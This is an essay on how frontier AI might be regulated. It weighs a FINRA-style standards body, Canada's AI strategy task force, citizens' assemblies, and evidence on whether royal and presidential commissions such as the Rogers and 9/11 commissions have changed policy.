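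British law has limited power over frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A UK regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would have much less control over how a company trained it in California.

The committee also has no power to make the government act. On 30 November, 12 days after the report came out, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to negotiate an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement did not include a bill. It is too early to call this a refusal, but the MPs had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. *Human Rights and the Regulation of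 AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for immediate action on AI regulation in September.

### A standards body on the brokerage model

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator on 14 July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit frontier models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

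The voluntary stage could start without Congress, so this is one of the faster options. The compulsory stage would probably need a law, as FINRA's does.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, former officials and policy specialists Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy set out what the body would need in order to work. They compare companies paying for their own evaluation with the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which firms issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. They propose separating the funding, so that only neutral funders would pay for writing the safety standards and industry would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Companies would have to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

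Nguyen and colleagues also want rules for handling secret findings to be in place before any are made. A test might show that a model can attack a power grid, and publishing the details would help an attacker. They suggest public ratings, confidential reports to the developer and classified details for government. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have seats on the body. It would also need to offer evaluators stable careers so that they did not treat the job as a route into an AI company.

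The most awkward problem for proponents of an immediate regulator is measurement. They say there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate for one version may mean little after an update. They want the regulator to certify a company's safety processes and continuous monitoring, and to admit that its early results are provisional. They insist that none of this is a reason to delay, but it weakens the claim that enough is already known to act, since a regulator that cannot measure danger reliably will struggle to justify blocking a model.

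A review 30 days before release would also miss much of the danger from automated research, because a company can use a model it never releases to build that model's successor. Nguyen and colleagues would extend access to internal systems. Amodei's outline goes further and includes risk assessments before training or internal use, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one (Common Dreams).

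ARI opposes leaving standards to industry, pointing out that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It wants the government to set the standards and, at first, to check compliance, because no private market in independent assurance exists yet. That would take staff and money. The American government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million. This option would also be slower than "at once" suggests, because a regulator created in January would spend much of its first year hiring people and writing rules.

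### Does a commission give legislators a reason to wait?

California offers some support for Baird's view that Congress can legislate while a commission works. In September Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order convening the expert group and directing state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors (Random Lengths News). The group published its recommendations on 18 November. The support is limited because the governor had already signed both laws, so the group could not have delayed their passage. A better test will be whether California's legislature passes the new measures the group recommends.

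Little in the federal record suggests that panels caused the delay. Congress never created the commission Lieu proposed in 2023, and it still passed no frontier AI law in the following three years. The House task force might have given members a reason to wait during 2024, but only until it reported that December. Another 18 months passed before Obernolte and Trahan circulated their draft. The presidential veto, the dispute over state laws and the priorities of the Republican majority explain the delay better. The Australian government announced mandatory rules for frontier developers before a parliamentary inquiry had published its final report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

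A commission could still delay legislation in future. Legislators may never say openly that they are waiting for it to report, and a committee chair who hopes to avoid a vote can leave a bill off the agenda. A commission would also compete with bills for the attention of the few members and staff who understand the subject. Tracking similar bills before, during and after an inquiry would provide better evidence. If the bills stalled during the inquiry and moved again once it reported, the critics would have a strong case.

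The risk depends heavily on what happens while the commission sits. Without an interim rule, delay favours anyone who prefers no regulation. A pause like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill would make delay costly for the companies and give them a reason to want the rules finished. Both versions of that bill remain in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

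A narrower law is more likely to pass. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting could win enough votes in both parties to survive a veto. Congress could pass those measures first and leave the choice of safety thresholds to a commission, which could then use the incident reports.

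## The case that expert panels lack the authority to decide for the public

A commission that chose safety thresholds for frontier AI would be deciding how much danger other people should live with. Critics of expert panels object to this even when the experts are competent and honest.

Suppose engineers agree that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people, and that the medicines it helps to develop would save 200 lives. The expected loss is 100 lives, so release is the better choice if only the number of lives matters. People who accept both figures could still disagree about release, and more testing would not resolve their disagreement. Some might oppose it because a catastrophe seems worse to them than the same number of deaths spread over many years, or because the people at risk are not the people who would get the medicines.

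The argument from values is that a safety limit combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger to accept and who should bear it. Training in machine learning improves the estimate but not the judgement. In a democracy, everyone affected has an equal claim to make that judgement, either directly or through representatives they can vote out. Voters do not elect the members of an expert panel and cannot remove them, so the panel can advise on the limit but has no right to set it.

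One objection is that legislatures often let unelected people, such as central bankers and judges, make decisions that involve values. Most people accept this when lawmakers have set the goal and can change it. Congress has not set a goal for frontier AI, so a commission that picked a threshold now would also be setting the goal. The British MPs who called for an AI regulator in November avoided this problem by leaving the acceptable level of risk to ministers.

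Expert commissions can raise democratic concerns even if they only advise. The philosopher Stephen Turner argues in *What Is the Problem with Experts?* (2001) that expertise gives some citizens a kind of power that the rest cannot easily check, and that a state treating one group's opinions as authoritative is no longer neutral between its citizens' views. A minister who cannot assess a panel's advice may have little choice but to follow it.

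The political scientist Roger Pielke proposed a remedy in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished advisers who argue for one policy from "honest brokers", who set out a range of policies and the likely consequences of each. He especially criticized scientists who present the policy they prefer as though the evidence required it. An AI commission that followed his advice might give Congress three possible thresholds, with the estimated risk and cost of each, without recommending one.

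This would help, but someone still has to choose the three. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government, examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators. She found that advisers and officials negotiated where science stopped and policy began. On her account, values also affect which harms a panel studies and how much proof it demands. An AI panel that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons but ignores their effect on wages has made a value judgement before it has any results.

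### Canada's task force and its critics

On 26 September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, launched an AI Strategy Task Force and a "30-day national sprint" to gather views on a new national strategy (Government of Canada, 2025). The federal industry department (ISED) lists the panel's eventual 28 members under eight themes in *AI Strategy Task Force*. Ten members covered AI adoption, commercialisation and the growth of Canadian companies. Four covered safety and public trust, including the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. The other members included a researcher from a public-sector union, the head of a First Nations technology organisation and a co-president of LawZero, which works on AI safety.

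Solomon defended the short timetable by saying "We can't talk ourselves to death on this" (BetaKit, *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*). He thought the panel was balanced, but Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told CKOM it was "skewed towards industry voices". The original panel had no member from Canada's Black communities, and the government added a Black law student after Black academics protested (Scassa, *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*).

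The members consulted their own networks and wrote 32 separate reports instead of agreeing on one. Meanwhile, more than 11,300 people and organisations answered an online survey, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Only three of the survey's 26 questions concerned safety and trust. The department used several language models to sort the 64,600 answers and the experts' reports into themes, and staff checked the results.

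The department's summary did not say how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords and found language about AI's economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about its harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts show what people mentioned, which may differ from what they wanted. The near-tie is still striking because more than half the questions were about research, adoption and business growth.

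Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the summary also made the experts seem more united than they were. Some task force members wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The summary left out most of this dispute and presented trust as a shared goal. Geist relied partly on summaries he made with AI tools, but the department published all 32 reports, so others can check his reading.

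Scassa noticed something similar in the treatment of the public's answers. Respondents had asked for strict regulation, penalties and liability laws, but the conclusion stressed certification, audits and AI literacy, which she considers little more than self-regulation unless the law backs them.

These criticisms apply more to the government than to its experts. The task force wrote separate, conflicting reports, which gave ministers something close to the range of options Pielke recommends. Officials working for an elected minister then played down the differences. The minister had also chosen the members and the themes, which probably narrowed the debate more than anything the experts wrote.

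More than 160 organisations and individuals signed an open letter against the sprint that October, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*. They included Amnesty International's Canadian sections, women's shelters, privacy advocates and many academics. They refused to take part until the government extended the deadline to 2 February 2026, made the task force more representative and rewrote the survey, which they considered biased towards business. They applied the argument from values to the whole national strategy, writing in BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* that the question was whether using a technology "justifies the cost—whether human, environmental, or democratic".

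The government did not extend the public deadline, so the Canadian protesters ran their own People's Consultation on AI from January to 23 March 2026. They published guides for people with different levels of knowledge and encouraged local groups to hold their own discussions. By the end the letter had 275 signatories, according to an email from the organisers that Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list. Critics of New York City's task force on automated decisions had responded similarly in 2019, with a "shadow report".

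The People's Consultation on AI sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several mentioned job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory human rights assessments of AI in the public sector, and one discussion group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI.

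The government released its strategy on 4 June. In his foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister credits the official consultation and the task force but does not name the People's Consultation. Several measures match the task force's advice. The government will be an early customer of Canadian AI companies, build computing capacity under Canadian control, speed up the entry of skilled workers and create a certification scheme for trustworthy products. This overlap is weak evidence of the task force's influence, since the government had chosen most of those themes before the task force began work.

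The protesters can cite promises of stronger privacy law and rules on deepfakes and online harms, but ministers may well have made those promises without the protest. The strategy contains no plan for a general AI law, according to Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that signed the open letter, complains that public concerns have received "short shrift" in a national debate dominated by the technology industry.

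The strategy cites figures showing that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity. It presents this mainly as a shortage of trust and training that holds back adoption, while the critics see a judgement on the technology that the government ought to respect. Experts cannot decide between those readings on technical grounds, although better evidence about why people distrust AI would help.

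The task force has disbanded, but Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October to advise on carrying out the strategy. ISED describes its members as public and private "stakeholders".

### Choosing citizens by lot

A citizens' assembly is the best-known alternative for people who want the public to make these judgements but doubt that surveys or open consultations can do it. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then select members by lot from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. They usually pay members, which helps people with little spare time or money attend. Members hear from and question experts who disagree, discuss the issue in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

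Citizens' assemblies have dealt with divisive moral questions before. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended lifting the constitutional ban on most abortions, and voters lifted it in a referendum the following year.

Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers in Manchester used a smaller version, called a citizens' jury, to study AI in 2019. They ran two five-day juries of 18 people each. The jurors considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme. In each case they chose between three systems, and the more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions.

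*Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy, partly because it could expose bias or help a rejected applicant improve. The paper concludes that the public may care less about explanations in health care than professionals often assume.

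These juries showed that people without technical training can weigh a trade-off in AI and distinguish between its uses. But they had only 36 members, and the organisers had already chosen the cases and simplified the technology. The jurors also knew how accurate each system was. A jury on frontier AI would have to set a limit while the experts briefing it disagreed about whether the chance of catastrophe was negligible or substantial.

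Assemblies also have a problem of authority, because voters neither elect their members nor have the power to remove them. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens have no more reason to defer blindly to a randomly chosen group than to any other small group. A random sample may resemble the public at the start, but after several weekends of briefings its members know things that most people don't, and their views may have moved away from the public's. In Ireland, a referendum gave everyone else a say. If an assembly's recommendations went to a legislature, elected representatives would make the final choice.

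### Can stakeholders represent the public?

Supporters of commissions think it is simpler to put people with different values on the panel, as Lieu's 2023 bill would have done. A union official can give a more detailed account of how a rule would affect workers than a randomly chosen citizen could after a few days of briefings, and her union's members can replace her. Organisations can also keep pressing the government after a panel has reported, whereas a citizens' assembly usually disbands.

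Critics reply that organised interests are not the public. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. An AI company facing a costly rule has a strong reason to seek a seat on the panel, while millions of people who each face a small additional risk may have nobody to represent them. Whoever appoints the panel also decides which interests count, and one law student could not speak for all Black Canadians.

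The same point applies to the protesters in Canada. Their organisations represented people the task force had neglected, but the 65 submissions and the 11,300 responses to the official survey all came from people who chose to take part. The open letter probably does not reflect the views of the third of Canadians who think AI is good for society.

A mixed panel is therefore better suited to finding out whom a rule would hurt than to deciding how much risk everyone should accept. It could leave that decision to an assembly or a legislature.

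How much this objection matters in practice depends on whether citizens and experts would choose different limits. Researchers could test this by giving the same evidence and the same amount of time to several groups of randomly chosen citizens, several groups of AI specialists and several mixed groups. Each participant would first estimate how likely a model was to cause a disaster, then state the highest probability at which they would still allow its release. Researchers need both figures because a specialist who favours release may think a disaster is less likely, rather than be willing to accept a higher risk.

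If the specialists and the citizens chose similar limits, an expert panel could reasonably stand in for the public on that question, although people who oppose unelected decision-makers on principle would still object. If specialists and citizens who agreed on the probability still chose different limits, the critics would have good evidence that experts were substituting their own values for the public's. The randomly chosen groups would also have to agree reasonably well with one another. If their limits varied as much as those of the specialists, no single assembly could claim to have found the level of risk the public would accept.

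## Have royal and presidential commissions changed policy

An advisory commission has no effect unless someone acts on its report. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Barack Obama mocked John McCain's proposal for a commission on the financial crisis as "Washington-speak for 'we'll get back to you later'", according to KPBS's *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010). By the summer of 2010 he had set up several himself, including commissions on the federal deficit and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Researchers who have tracked commissions' recommendations disagree about how often the recommendations have any effect, partly because they measure influence differently.

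### Counting, tracing and asking what would have happened anyway

The simplest method is to count how many recommendations were adopted. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) cites a count by staff of the Thirlwall Inquiry, an investigation into the deaths of babies at an English hospital. They reviewed 29 British inquiries from 1994 onwards and found that 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations had been adopted, or about one in five.

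Thomas Wolanin's *Presidential Advisory Commissions* (1975) was the first systematic study of the subject. For each of 99 commissions from Truman's presidency to Nixon's, Wolanin asked whether the government had carried out significant or major recommendations, by law or by administrative action. Hagenstein's *Commissions and Public Land Policies* (1977) reports that it had done so for 58% of them. A commission could count as a success on Wolanin's measure but a failure on Thirlwall's if the government adopted only one important proposal out of fifty.

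Later writers have disagreed about what Wolanin found. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) puts the share at roughly half, while Moore's *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission* (1985) puts it at over two-thirds. Moore may have used the wrong figure, since Wolanin also found that presidents had supported significant recommendations from 68% of the commissions.

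Tracing a single recommendation to a decision takes more work but gives better evidence of cause. Tama, a political scientist, did this for a commission that President George W. Bush appointed in February 2004, days after his chief weapons inspector told Congress there were probably no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Bush mainly wanted to calm a dispute that threatened his re-election, and few people expected much from the panel. In March 2005 the commission, chaired by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, unanimously made 74 proposals. One was to combine three FBI divisions into a national security service whose budget the new director of national intelligence would control.

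The FBI's director opposed the idea, and the White House had not considered anything on that scale before the report. Bush endorsed it, one of his advisers pressed reluctant agency heads to comply, and within a year the FBI had its new branch. A senior FBI official told Tama that this would not have happened without the commission. The official's account is better evidence than a commissioner's would be, because the FBI had no reason to flatter the commission.

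Counting the recommendations a government adopted, or tracing a policy back to a commission, shows little about the commission's influence if the government would have acted anyway. In 1973 the Australian government of Gough Whitlam appointed a judge, Edward Woodward, to lead a royal commission on Aboriginal land rights. He reported in 1974, and the government introduced a land rights bill in October 1975. In 1976 Malcolm Fraser's conservative government introduced its own bill, and key elements of it followed Woodward's recommendations. The commission therefore does extremely well on a simple count of recommendations adopted.

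But *Royal Commissions and Policy Influence* (Mintrom, O'Neill and O'Connor, 2020) points out that Woodward's terms of reference were to advise on how to recognise traditional land rights in the Northern Territory, not whether to do so. The government had already made the main decision, so his influence on it was close to zero, however many of his recommendations became law. He had more influence on the details. He may also have helped the policy survive the change of government by presenting land rights as simple justice and as the fulfilment of earlier promises. Nobody can be sure of that without knowing what Fraser would have done without the report.

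A commission may help a government win votes for a policy it already wants. In the early 1980s President Reagan wanted money for the MX nuclear missile but was regularly 50 to 100 votes short in the House. A bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, proposed a compromise that included the missile, and Congress funded it. Moore, who was arguing for another commission at the time, credits the panel with winning votes that no executive agency could have won. Baird and others hope an AI commission would change minds in Congress in the same way.

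Counting adopted recommendations can also overstate the influence of a long inquiry. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 studies, notes that other bodies may have dealt with many of the issues by the time an inquiry reports. If the inquiry then recommends what those bodies have already done, their work will be counted as its influence.

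### What the larger studies found

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who had analysed every presidential commission over a 20-year period, gives a much gloomier account than Wolanin. Her article *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004) was mainly about how presidents use commissions, such as to build support for their plans, gather information or broker agreement between factions. In the 2010 KPBS interview, she said that commissions were "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but had great political value. According to Tama, she had also found that government agencies ignored the vast majority of proposals from intelligence commissions in the decade before the attacks of September 2001. Zegart and Wolanin could both be right, since a commission can get one important proposal adopted while most of its others fail.

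Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He used two measures of impact to test statistically which kinds of commission had more of it, and traced the work of eight terrorism commissions in detail. He found that commissions formed after a disaster or scandal changed policy more often than those the president or Congress had set up in calmer times to advance a policy, even though politicians had frequently appointed the crisis commissions to deflect blame. Commissions also had more impact if the executive branch had appointed them and if their mandate was narrow.

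Tama's study is the most careful of the American ones, but it compares commissions only with one another. A disaster creates pressure for reform as well as for a commission, so some of the reforms that followed the crisis panels he studied would probably have happened without them. His interviews address this problem for particular cases, such as the FBI reorganisation. A statistical answer would require comparing these crises with similar ones after which nobody appointed a commission.

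The Australian evidence also conflicts. Mintrom and colleagues studied three royal commissions that had clearly changed policy: Woodward's, the one on the 2009 Victorian bushfires, and the one on child sexual abuse in institutions. They found that the commissioners had described the problem in terms that appealed across political divides, worked with groups already campaigning on it, and written recommendations with implementation in mind. Victoria's government accepted all but one of the bushfire recommendations and committed more than A$900 million to them. But Mintrom says in *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice* that the team selected these three successes from some 130 royal commissions. Failed commissions may have used the same methods.

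*A return to the classics?*, a study in the Australian Journal of Political Science, tracked 444 recommendations from six royal commissions and drew on interviews with people who had a stake in each. It concluded that Australian governments this century had not extensively implemented royal commissions' recommendations, and it advised future commissioners to design proposals that could survive a hostile public service.

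British researchers have focused on what happens after an inquiry reports. A 2017 study by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, examined 68 public inquiries held since 1990. Only six had received dedicated follow-up from a parliamentary select committee, according to the institute's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*. Ministers do not have to act on an inquiry's report or explain why they reject a recommendation, and the inquiry ceases to exist once it reports (Wired-Gov, *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*).

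In September 2024 the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee called the failure to carry out accepted recommendations "inexcusable". The committee heard from witnesses but did not do a statistical study. Some of them told it that the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, might never have happened if the government had acted on an inquest into an earlier tower-block fire (UK Parliament, *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*, 2024). The committee wanted a parliamentary body to track recommendations and question ministers about them.

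The government accepted six of the committee's nine recommendations the following February. That June, the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) observed that the question of how to get inquiry recommendations implemented was still unresolved. Ministers can easily accept a recommendation without acting on it, so studies that treat acceptance as implementation will overstate what commissions achieve.

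### Why some commissions do better than others

The studies disagree most about whether a commission needs a crisis to change policy. Tama thinks panels rarely overturn existing policy without one. But Wolanin found a fairly high success rate among commissions that presidents had mostly appointed to analyse policy. Responding to a crisis was the fourth most common of the five purposes he listed. The findings may differ because Wolanin did not require proof that a commission had caused the change. Lupo (2014) is more sceptical than Tama that crises lead to policy change. In *What Happened to the 9/11 Commission?*, she compares that commission with American commissions on race riots and concludes that both "managed" a crisis without understanding it, and that little policy change followed.

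Other evidence supports Tama's advice to keep the mandate narrow. Moore contrasts Scowcroft's panel, which gave the administration a detailed legislative package, with a 1969 commission on the causes of violence, which proposed a broad reorganisation of criminal justice and had little effect. The Australian commission on child sexual abuse is an exception. It made 409 recommendations to governments, churches, schools and others, and Mintrom and colleagues report that many took effect. The commission called organisations back to ask what they had changed since their first hearing, which few commissions have time to do.

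Commissions seem more likely to change policy when their members agree, but the wording they agree on can be too vague to use. More than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied reported unanimously, he wrote in The Wilson Quarterly (2011), and he believes politicians take a unanimous report from a politically mixed panel as a sign that its proposals are safe to support. In Australia, disagreement between the aged care commissioners gave the government more freedom to choose the recommendations that suited it, according to The Conversation's *We studied 50 years of royal commissions*. Hagenstein, who worked for a commission on public land, warns that members often reach consensus by making their recommendations too vague to turn into law. An AI commission could, for example, unanimously endorse "appropriate testing" and give Congress nothing specific to enact.

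Tama thinks it also matters who appoints the panel, because a president can act quickly while public attention lasts, and congressional leaders tend to choose more partisan members. Yet ministers appoint every British public inquiry, and the Thirlwall count is still low. Executive appointment may speed up a commission without making the executive more willing to follow its recommendations. Different parties will control Congress and the White House from January, but that need not ruin an investigation. The research behind a Brookings paper (2016) found that divided government neither hindered good investigations nor was the main cause of bad ones.

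Tama argues that most commissions owe their influence more to political credibility than to specialised knowledge. If that also holds for AI, a panel of the best machine-learning researchers might write an excellent report but have less effect than a panel of respected former politicians who had learned enough about the technology from such researchers.

A commission's credibility with politicians may not extend to voters. *Attitudes toward delegation to presidential commissions* reports four survey experiments that compared a president acting alone with one handing the matter to a commission. Respondents approved of both about equally and did not expect the commission's policies to work better.

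### Three inquiries into technological accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October the commission reported that the accident would have been minor if people had not made it worse. It blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a regulator that paid too much attention to equipment, and recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator.

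Carter and Congress did not adopt that proposal but made smaller legal changes. A 1980 reorganisation plan gave the NRC's chairman more power, and Congress required better emergency planning for nuclear plants. The agencies changed more than the law did. The NRC imposed dozens of new requirements on training, control rooms and instruments, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took charge of planning for the area around each plant. But Kemeny's panel deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC's own investigators were studying the accident at the same time and recommended many of the same technical changes.

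In industry, the main change was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the companies running American reactors set up in 1979 to inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, spend weeks at a plant and grade it. The institute keeps the detailed results confidential but shows chief executives how their plants compare with everyone else's. The grades can also affect a company's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed INPO's success partly to a fear that another serious accident anywhere would ruin the whole industry.

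INPO cannot close a plant, and Rees found that it relied on the backing of the regulator, the NRC. For years INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the owner to change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

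The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably owed more to the Three Mile Island accident, and to fear of what the government might do about it, than to the Kemeny report's recommendation of an industry programme of standards and independent evaluation. Nuclear companies had announced INPO before the report came out, and the report mentioned the "recently created" institute as a possible way to carry out the programme. A simple count of adopted recommendations would still include INPO.

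The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan gave a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, 120 days to find out why. It traced the explosion to the failure, in cold weather, of a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. It also found that the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching, and that their managers had overruled them under pressure from NASA.

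Congress passed no major safety law in response to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger disaster, although it paid for a replacement shuttle. Most of the changes were at NASA, which agreed to carry out all nine of the commission's recommendations. It redesigned the booster joint with oversight from an independent panel, created a new safety office at headquarters and did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988. Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had to build and test the new joint, and commercial satellite owners returned to uncrewed rockets after President Reagan ended most commercial launches on the shuttle.

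NASA adopted nearly all of the Rogers Commission's recommendations, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts. The board that investigated found a different physical cause, insulating foam that had damaged a wing. It also found that managers had again grown used to a known fault, and that the safety office lacked the independence and authority the Rogers Commission had intended. NASA had fixed the joint properly but changed its organisation much less effectively, although both would count equally as adopted recommendations.

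The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. President Obama appointed a seven-member commission led by Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican president. The commission reported in January 2011 that the disaster reflected failures across the industry and in its regulation, not only at the companies involved.

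Congress adopted one major proposal in 2012, when it directed 80% of the water-pollution penalties from the spill to restoring the Gulf region. It passed no general law on drilling safety and did not raise the $75 million limit on a company's liability for damages, which later rose only with inflation. The Interior Department did more, but it started before the commission could advise it. Just before Obama created the commission, the department announced that it would break up its offshore drilling agency, which had both collected oil revenue and policed safety. It issued new rules on well design and safety management three months before the commission's report. In 2016 it issued a stricter rule on preventing blowouts, parts of which it relaxed in 2019.

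The commission wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO, separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API) because the API lobbies for oil companies. But in 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the API. Several large companies had already begun building equipment to cap a runaway well.

In all three cases, agencies and companies changed before the law did, often before the commission had finished, knowing that Congress could impose something harsher. The commissions were most useful for explaining how ordinary decisions had led to disaster, which those agencies and companies had good reason to avoid examining. They had less success when they recommended taking power away from an institution.

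### Commissioners who stayed to press their case

Most commissions disband soon after they report, when the work of getting their recommendations adopted has barely begun. In the mid-1970s GAO, Congress's audit agency, complained that study commissions' reports received inadequate follow-up. Several panels have since found ways to keep working after they report.

The 9/11 Commission, with five members from each party, unanimously made 41 recommendations in July 2004. When it officially closed that August, the members raised private money for the 9/11 Public Discourse Project and kept making speeches, testifying and talking to the press. Relatives of the victims lobbied Congress alongside them. In December Congress passed the intelligence reform act, which created a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre.

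A year later the former commissioners graded the government on each recommendation, giving one A-minus, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds, five Fs and two incompletes. Democrats made the unfinished items part of their 2006 campaign, won both chambers and passed a second law in 2007. In 2011 a successor group led by the commission's two chairmen judged nine of the 41 recommendations still unfinished. One was to concentrate congressional oversight of homeland security in fewer committees. Committee chairs did not want to give up their jurisdiction, and some now do not want to give up jurisdiction over AI.

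Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, told KPBS that the 9/11 Commission was unusual and that he had shelves of commission reports on secrecy that had changed nothing. The Markle task force had proposed many of the commission's changes in information sharing two years earlier, and the attacks had already made some reform of the intelligence agencies very likely. The commission had a more obvious influence on the form of that reform.

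Some of its work has not lasted. The commission asked for a board to protect civil liberties from the new security measures, and Congress created one in 2004, but the board spent long periods without enough members to function. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members, which left it without a quorum again.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission planned from the beginning how to get its recommendations adopted. Congress set it up in 2018 to devise a strategy against serious cyberattacks, with four legislators, four senior officials and six outsiders as members. Its report in March 2020 made 82 recommendations, and its staff drafted bills for many of them, which the legislators on the panel could then introduce themselves. Congress put about 25 of the recommendations into the defence act passed at the start of 2021, including one for a national cyber director in the White House. A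 defence act is an unusually good way to get recommendations into law because Congress passes one every year.

After the commission closed, some of its members and staff continued as CSC 2.0, a project at a Washington think tank, and published yearly scores. By 2024 they judged that the government had fully implemented 48% of the original recommendations and was close to completing another third. In October 2025 they lowered the share fully implemented to 35%. They blamed cuts to cyber diplomacy, cuts to staff and funding at the government's main cybersecurity agency, and the closure of a forum where companies and officials had shared information. These scores come from the commission's advocates, but they had little reason to exaggerate the decline.

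The fall in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's implementation score suggests that an assessment made soon after an AI commission reports may overstate its lasting effect. A recommendation that depends on an agency's budget can be reversed without a vote in Congress. A statutory duty is harder to remove, although a government can leave it unenforced.

Follow-up on a commission's recommendations need not depend on former commissioners. According to UK Parliament, Neil Comrie, who worked on implementing the Victorian bushfire recommendations, gave evidence about that experience to the Lords committee. Brian Langstaff, who chaired Britain's inquiry into contaminated blood, kept it open after his final report to monitor the government's response. McKee and colleagues explain that he could do so only because his terms of reference included that response. An AI commission could have the same power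 if its terms of reference included the government's response from the start.

### A commission on a disaster that had not happened

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that computers and automatic machinery would cause mass unemployment, and some members of Congress wanted laws to restrain automation. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. President Johnson chose its 14 members, who included the economist Robert Solow, the head of IBM and the leader of the car workers' union. Their job was to judge how fast technology was changing, how it would affect employment over the next ten years and what the government should do about it, rather than to investigate an accident.

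Their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), found that technical change had sped up but not nearly enough to make work scarce. It argued that machines eliminated particular jobs, while the total number of jobs depended mainly on demand in the economy. The commissioners still thought that the people who lost those jobs needed help, and they recommended public employment for workers who could not find other work, a minimum income for every family and free education through two years of college. The union members complained that the report lacked urgency.

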